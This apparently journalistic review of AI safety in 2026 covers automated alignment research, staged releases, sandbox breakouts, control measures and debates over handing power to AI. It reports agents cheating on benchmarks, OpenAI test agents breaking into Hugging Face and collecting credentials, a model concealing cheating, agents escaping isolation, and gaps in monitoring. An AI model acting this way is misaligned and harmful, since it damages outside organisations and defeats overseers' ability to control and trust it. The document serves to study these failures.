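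Some agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher. Another was supposed to have the student predict whether programs were correct, but it ran the programs and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader test, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents spent up to two days inventing ways to train a small model, and three to five benchmarks scored every attempt. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced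 the model's general abilities. The agents reduced all ten failures, and their methods also worked on a benchmark they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' result, 85% of the way to a perfect score, with 20% for the average human idea. This exaggerates the gap, because the best human idea came much closer. The team also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly rerunning the same method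 to get a higher score by chance.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and, in 60 hours, got it 65% of the way to a perfect score on automated audits. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, got 72% of the way. The result is encouraging for the plan to use each model to align the next, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the audits covered only the ten known failures.

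In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave agents running Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

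The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their budget. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the results fit METR's finding that models are weak at tasks that require judgment. Agents seem to be good at improving a score that people have chosen well, but much worse at deciding what to investigate or whether they have found an answer.

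### Research that people can't check

Better agents would not necessarily solve the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could do a lot of alignment research without intending to sabotage it and still convince people that a dangerous system is safe. The research is meant to estimate how likely the next system is to be pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests, then judge how much those reveal about the system in real use. Even experts can get that judgment wrong in the same way.

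Other sciences correct such errors by trying things out. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory undermined it. That mistake did little harm, but if researchers overestimate the safety of a powerful AI system, they may find out only after deploying it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. And agents that are copies of one model may all rely on the same false assumption. If a theory of how models behave has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, a thousand papers that depend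 on it still have a one-in-twenty chance of all being worthless.

Scalable oversight ought to help people assess the safety of stronger systems, but existing methods don't fit this task well. They usually break a question into smaller ones that a person can answer, then combine the answers in a simple way. Safety assessments also include questions on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, and the uncertainties in the answers are related in ways that nobody fully understands. Human judges may also get worse with practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automated systems erodes the skills needed to supervise them, and that training on this poorer oversight could make the problem worse. Automated research is safest to rely on when people can check its results, as with a formal proof or a good benchmark, but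 many of the most important questions about superintelligence can't yet be put in that form.

### Irving's view of the companies' plans

Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute before co-founding Resolution, a non-profit that studies alignment. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded on 29 June 2026, he described the leading companies' plans as versions of the same mixture of training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour to correct it. "I think that could work," he said, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will.

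His main reason is that all the evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent, and he expects an important change when systems pass human level. He has seen good behaviour fail to carry over to a new task before. Around 2022, his colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they then taught it to write poetry, it wrote horribly racist poems. The team could see what had gone wrong and change the training, which may not be possible with a superintelligence.

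Irving still thinks well-designed oversight could work against a very capable opponent. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate would wait until enough of his opponents had left the chamber and then call a vote. An equally skilled rival could have pointed out the trick, and the Senate could have changed its rules. Debate is meant to provide such a rival, so it requires two systems of similar ability that really work against each other.

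Companies also monitor the reasoning that models write out before acting. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI reports that this is substantially harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its earlier models.

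## Whether staged release has caught failures in time

Developers expect monitoring and gradual release to reveal failures while people can still correct them. Events in 2026 tested this expectation harder than those of any earlier year, because the strongest models could now break into other organisations' computers, and some did so without being told to.

### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI sorted users of its cybersecurity models into tiers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, in April individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request team access, and researchers who needed the most permissive tools could apply for an invitation. Only users in the top tier got the specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

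GPT-6 Astra needed more caution because it was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, a rating the company announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI gave Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers.

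Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave businesses access first so that they could deal with their own vulnerabilities. A few days gave them little time to do so, and withholding the strongest functions therefore probably protected people more than the phased schedule did. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to widen access.

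At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal part of business. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

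GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example from 2026 of gradual deployment working as its supporters say it should. Testers compared it with the previous model, saw that it was worse, and stopped it before any customer used it. They could do so because it misbehaved during the tests.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in happened during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to learn what its models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

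| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload an internal service. Security staff rebuild it, which happens to delete the agents' message board, and testing resumes. The agents set up a new board |
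| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert prompts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, tells Hugging Face and discloses its role |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and three days after the victim had announced it. One of OpenAI's teams had seen the first signs more than seven weeks before the alert, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Two employees had also warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned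 It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Fortune reports that the incident also affected four other services, which OpenAI did not name. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

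OpenAI found that the agents were mainly looking for a way to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

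Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group, as instrumental convergence would predict. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because the attack was outside its instructions, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

### Other breaches

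Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, but Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so the public learned of the earliest test at least three months after it took place. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google and Meta have disclosed that their models also escaped from test environments and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge.

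By one count, OpenAI has had about a dozen incidents in which its systems misbehaved. Some involved breaking into organisations or trying to, with targets that included the websites of US government agencies. Others involved misbehaviour such as hiding mistakes and inventing data. The company did not always volunteer what it knew. In the spring, its agents hijacked a disused German wiki. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. The public found out when Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI answered that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The company also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it.

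On 16 September OpenAI began publishing regular reports of misbehaviour, starting with six cases, the earliest from October 2025. In one, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. OpenAI warned that the cases don't show how often such misbehaviour happens. It also reviewed old records and found unauthorised activity by its agents, which it had told more than 100 organisations about by late October.

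### Failures before any release

No restriction on customer access could have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model. The agents that broke out in Anthropic's tests were also working for their developer. A laboratory has to train and test a model before it can decide who should have it, and a model that can attack other computers is already dangerous at that stage.

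OpenAI's rules left much of this period uncovered. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capability without adequate safeguards, but required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. As of July, OpenAI had not placed any model at that level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases.

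Customers had better protection than Hugging Face did. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, which it used on most internal coding work and many training runs but not on the original test. Both measures existed before July, so part of the remedy was to use them earlier in a model's development.

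### The pauses in training

On 7 August, after the attack, OpenAI halted internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security standard. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, which added about 20% to the computing required. After a serious alert, staff were to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

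A second incident in September led to a wider pause. A research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but the Chinese outlet IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and a Turkish account of OpenAI's technical report both give 20 September. The later date must be right, because OpenAI says it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

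Detection was much faster this time. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Durum ciddi* ("The situation is serious"), the model got its first outside answer at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alarm at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. Yet the model kept running until 12:34, about two hours longer than the 30-minute rule seems to allow. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, but someone still has to give the order.

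During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. But The Tribune reports that, according to OpenAI, agents could not easily have used any of these escape routes without its monitors noticing. The company fixed the flaws, barred live internet access from its frontier training, and announced the restart on 23 October.

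Outside reviewers were less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

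Anthropic chose to delay its next model before training began. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied. It assigned more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work, and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also began to wait 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. That rule applies the idea of staged release to the laboratory's own use, where the failures of 2026 began. (Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days.)

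### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the practice to industries where failures can kill people. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. The developer could support this claim by arguing that the model is unlikely to attack anything, that it cannot leave its isolated test computer, and that staff would detect an escape and stop it in time. Each of these arguments would need its own evidence.

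As early as 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

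Several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains that any incident would count against the managers in charge of training in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. That rule would not have stopped the September run, because a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes.

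The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes further safeguards. Developers would keep records that agents cannot alter. They would also measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and training could not continue if that rate exceeded a set limit. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training wouldn't teach it to write reasoning that evades the monitors. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need other rules once its staff began using a model.

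The July attack shows why good documentation can still mislead. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated computers its agents escaped from, and a safety case written in June could have cited those tests, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody at the company knew about. A safety case that also had to show how staff would detect and stop an escape would have been more useful, because someone would have had to explain why the monitors weren't running during the test in which the agents escaped.

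By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases along with other new processes, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that during research it relied heavily on isolation and security, because it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Company managers still decide whether a safety case is good enough, and in the months before July some of them put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings.

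### Two readings of 2026

In the laboratories' view, gradual deployment worked as intended, because agents caused limited harm, people stopped them, and the companies learned why it had happened. OpenAI took more than seven weeks to act on the first signs of trouble in May, but in September its monitors raised the alarm in 12 minutes. Testers then held back a deceptive model. Amodei argues, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, though never zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Frenkel and colleagues that the trouble was in some sense specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have very bad security and sloppy training. If so, better management could fix much of it, although breaches at Anthropic, Google and Meta suggest that the problem extends beyond OpenAI.

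Pessimists can point out that Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The agents also did little to hide their intentions, writing out their doubts and plans in reasoning that a monitor could have read. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that nobody could learn from a failure that let a system take over, as OpenAI did from this one.

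When OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitors, they raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September the model ran for about two and a half hours after the alert. With the same delay in July, staff would probably have stopped the attack more than a day before the breach. But agents working twenty times faster could have breached Hugging Face about an hour and a half after the alert, before anyone stopped them.

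The replay was also an easier test than a new attack would be, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the original incident to improve its monitoring. The company is working towards systems that stop severe incidents without waiting for a person. These would help against faster agents, but only if the agents' behaviour still set off an alarm.

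## Whether control can be given away gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control by handing a little more work to AI each year because the last handover went well. This could happen even if every system did what its users asked and none sought power. Alarms and automatic stops would not prevent it, because they catch systems that do something their developers have forbidden. Gradual deployment would then lead to the loss of control it is meant to prevent.

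*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes. A laboratory that tests one model at a time would probably not foresee it. Much of the work of managing it would fall to whoever brings AI into workplaces and whoever makes sure people can still afford to live.

### Why institutions have served people

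Kulveit and his co-authors say that economies, states and cultures today give people a fair amount of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think a less visible reason matters more: these institutions need people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, a share that has barely changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies sell what people want because people have money, which they get mainly because companies need their work.

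Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. Governments funded mainly by oil, known as rentier states, rely less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Even culture has depended on people, since an ideology that ruined its followers usually declined with them.

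Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complex work, but AI might take over the complex work as well. A hypothetical insurer has two million policies and 2,000 claims handlers. A rival has AI settle its claims, which saves $40 a policy, and cuts its prices by $30. The insurer has to do the same or lose its customers. It keeps some managers to approve large payments, but this adds two days to each claim, and the rival now pays within minutes. So the managers start checking one payment in fifty, and later only the ones that customers complain about. Fifteen years on, no AI system has disobeyed anyone, but the directors choose between plans that AI has drawn up because nobody left at the company knows the business well enough to propose another.

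The former claims handlers can no longer strike, and they have less to spend. Suppose the same thing happens across the economy and labour's share of GDP falls from 60% to 10%. Replacing the lost wages with state benefits would take half of GDP, about twice what the US federal government now spends. If the economy had also tripled in size, the same benefits would take only about 17% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might then live quite well. But those people would live on grants from a government that no longer needed their taxes, while the companies that did pay taxes could lobby it and shape public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because the benefits protect people from the economy by making them depend more on the state, just as the state has less reason to serve them. In the researchers' worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for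 land and energy.

The early stages might look like success. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise while AI does part of the work, then collapse shortly before it can do all of it. So ten years of rising pay would not refute the argument.

The argument's least secure step is the inference that institutions will stop serving people once they need them less. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments treat them well because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Kulveit could answer that Norway still needs its workers, and that pensioners live among people whose work the state needs. Both cases suggest that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them, though neither shows how they would fare if almost nobody's work was needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points to another assumption, that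 AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled at systems that still needed human judgement, or if adoption took decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would keep much of their leverage.

### Skill and dependence

In November 2026, Stuart Russell told NDTV about a similar slow path. An office worker teaches AI to do his work, the same happens at every level above him, and eventually the company can fire the people and let AI run it. The same can happen in governments and universities. As people do less of the thinking, they get worse at it and depend more on the machines, which Russell called a "vicious cycle" that leads in only one direction.

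There is some evidence that skills fade quickly. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, looking only at examinations done without it. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop.

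People also hand over personal decisions. In early 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude wrote a whole message about a personal matter and the user apparently sent it word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time. Users also rated such conversations more highly than others, so training on user approval could make the problem worse.

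Programmers have delegated the most to AI. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Other businesses are moving more slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026.

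A company's share of AI-written code doesn't show who is in control. An engineer can have AI write every line and still keep control by deciding what to build, understanding the result and being able to reject it. Approving changes without reading them gives up some control, even if AI wrote only a fifth of the code. The Census figure has a similar problem, because it counts a firm that uses a chatbot to write adverts the same as one whose agents choose its suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised, which would better reflect who is in control. It would also help to know how long each organisation could operate with its AI switched off.

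### Taking the work back

As long as AI systems accept correction, people can in principle take back anything they have delegated, but how hard that is depends on when they try. If a tenth of the people who can handle insurance claims retire or lose the skill each year, nine in ten are left after one year, and an insurer could rehire most of its staff. After fifteen years, only about one in five are left. Even in the first year, an insurer that was the only one to return to human handlers would have to charge more than its rivals or lose money. A law that made every insurer return to them would remove that obstacle.

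The insurer could also pay to keep some human handlers so that it could reverse the change later. If people went on handling 5% of claims, it would need 100 handlers and give up about $4 million of its $80 million in annual savings, or $2 a policy. If every handler could train three newcomers a year, 100 would become 400 after one year and 1,600 after two, and the company would have its full staff back during the third. But the company would have to decide to do this before the skills were gone, and the AI would have to be safe to keep running in the meantime. If the company discovered that its system was dangerous and had to switch it off that day, its staff could handle only 5% of claims. Reversal can therefore be affordable over several years but impossible in an emergency.

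Taking work back from AI also requires people who want to do so and have the power to insist. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* gives an example from China, where a system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The bureaucrats succeeded because the state still needed them, though the public might have preferred to keep the system. Some governments now want to rely on far fewer officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

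The same article argues that autocrats who replace their officials with AI will still depend on the engineers who run it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, likewise deny that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They may be right, but a few hundred well-paid engineers are a much weaker check on a ruler than an army and a civil service drawn from the whole population.

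Aligned AI might help people see where this is heading and resist it. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, is optimistic. He says in ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State* that citizens with coding agents may, for the first time, have better technology than the governments serving them. Farrell (2026), in *The downside of robot solutionism*, quotes an Economist article about British citizens who already use AI to file so many objections and appeals that the magazine fears they will overwhelm the bureaucracy. He compares the magazine's thinking to that of a comic-book consultant who meets complex problems with even more complicated solutions. If officials respond with AI too, more citizens may get what they are owed, but perhaps nobody on either side will have read the case.

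In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) expects that agencies will use AI to produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions if their incentives stay the same. Nick Caputo, whose more hopeful account Broughel was answering, agrees that agencies need the right incentives. So AI can make drift easier to notice and fight, but people with the power to change course still have to want to.

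### Handing over on purpose

Some people would deliberately give up control if AI were good enough, which Scott Alexander finds plausible. In *Against Against Handover* (Astral Codex Ten, published by late October 2026), he rejects "successionism", the view that AI should replace people or override their interests. He defends "handoverism", the view that putting aligned AI in positions of control might best serve people's own interests. He sees the state as a service provider and thinks people should use robot legislators if they provide order and coordination better than human ones.

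Alexander starts from much the same fact as Kulveit. Would-be tyrants fail today because they need workers and soldiers, who mostly believe in democracy. Once machines can replace both, whoever commands the machines can seize power. Requiring several leaders to approve each order doesn't solve this, because those leaders could seize power together. Alexander proposes building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself and would refuse to join a coup. He also imagines voters electing an AI president, and a parliament in which each citizen's personal AI negotiates and votes on their behalf.

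These proposals leave people with very different amounts of control. Citizens could overrule their personal AI on any vote, and could remove an AI president at the next election if elections still worked. Control of an AI army would be much harder to take back. AI soldiers that refuse a president's illegal orders would also have to refuse to let him retrain them, so if their idea of democracy were slightly wrong, it might be impossible to correct. Alexander admits that relying on them would be "more final" than relying on human soldiers.

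Zhou (2026) replied on 25 November in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objecting to a line he quotes from Alexander, that people should simply prompt a godlike, benevolent superintelligence with "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Zhou thinks perfect alignment is impossible because even a single mind is a coalition of competing wills. He argues that any permanent settlement between those wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it, so nobody should trust one force with authority over everyone. He also wants people to run their own lives and societies even where a machine would do it better.

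Human governments rule over conflicting wills too, so Zhou's argument is weak against an AI president whom voters could remove, though it is much stronger against a handover that nobody could undo. Alexander asks readers to assume that the AI is perfectly aligned. Under that assumption, the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether self-government is valuable in itself. Without it, being able to undo a mistake matters more than how well the AI would govern.

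On the day Zhou's reply appeared, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees associated with Dario Amodei think people will and should hand over authority to AI safely rather than fight to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* adds that Meta's Alexandr Wang has rejected any such handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, had encountered a view similar to the Anthropic employees' at a big laboratory she doesn't name. An employee there told her that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed.

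Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he said the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as designing a drug or writing software, which he is often happy to automate. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that he accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they talk about human agency while selling the same kind of automation.

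Kulveit's argument is a problem for this distinction, because people can hand governing over to AI one task at a time without ever voting to be governed by it. Amodei does accept limits on some tasks. He doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, and he would slow some deployments that threaten jobs. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would have started by asking whether to build AGI at all.

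Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements but doubts that he or anyone else has a plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover is worse, except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, in which people stay in control while aligned AI monitors other systems and keeps misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path will not achieve this. It would require a cap on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

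## How likely failure is, and how long it is worth waiting

Whether a cap on AI progress is worthwhile depends on how likely a superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and on how quickly that chance falls while people wait. Published estimates of the chance run from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 90%. There are no past cases to calculate it from, so people either break the question into steps and multiply the probabilities, or ask forecasters and AI researchers for their judgment.

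### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what it means to gain power over people. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps had already happened.

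| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
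| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A year later Carlsmith had raised his total from about 5% to more than 10%. The first two steps look much more likely now than in 2021, because companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Setting both to 100% and keeping the other four unchanged gives a total of about 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distrust this method because almost anything looks unlikely once someone has divided it into enough steps. One reason is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Six steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 26%, while six at 95% give 74%, and few people can say with confidence whether they mean 80% or 95%.

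The steps may also share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, because once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard and the other two become likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to include this adjustment, but it is difficult to imagine a world in which several alarming things have already happened and then judge the next one afresh.

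Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that safety requires. If developers must notice a problem, solve it, apply the solution and persuade their rivals to do the same, safety will look unlikely. Carlsmith's six steps also describe only one route to disaster, and leave out the slow handover that Kulveit and his colleagues fear. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the six steps got overall estimates from far below 1% to above 75%, so the steps are more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it.

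### What forecasters and researchers think

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tried to find out why such estimates differ so much. In 2023 it had 22 people debate AI risk and look together for evidence that would change their minds. Half were worried experts and half were sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. By the end, neither group had moved much towards the other, with the worried group putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics putting it at 0.12%.

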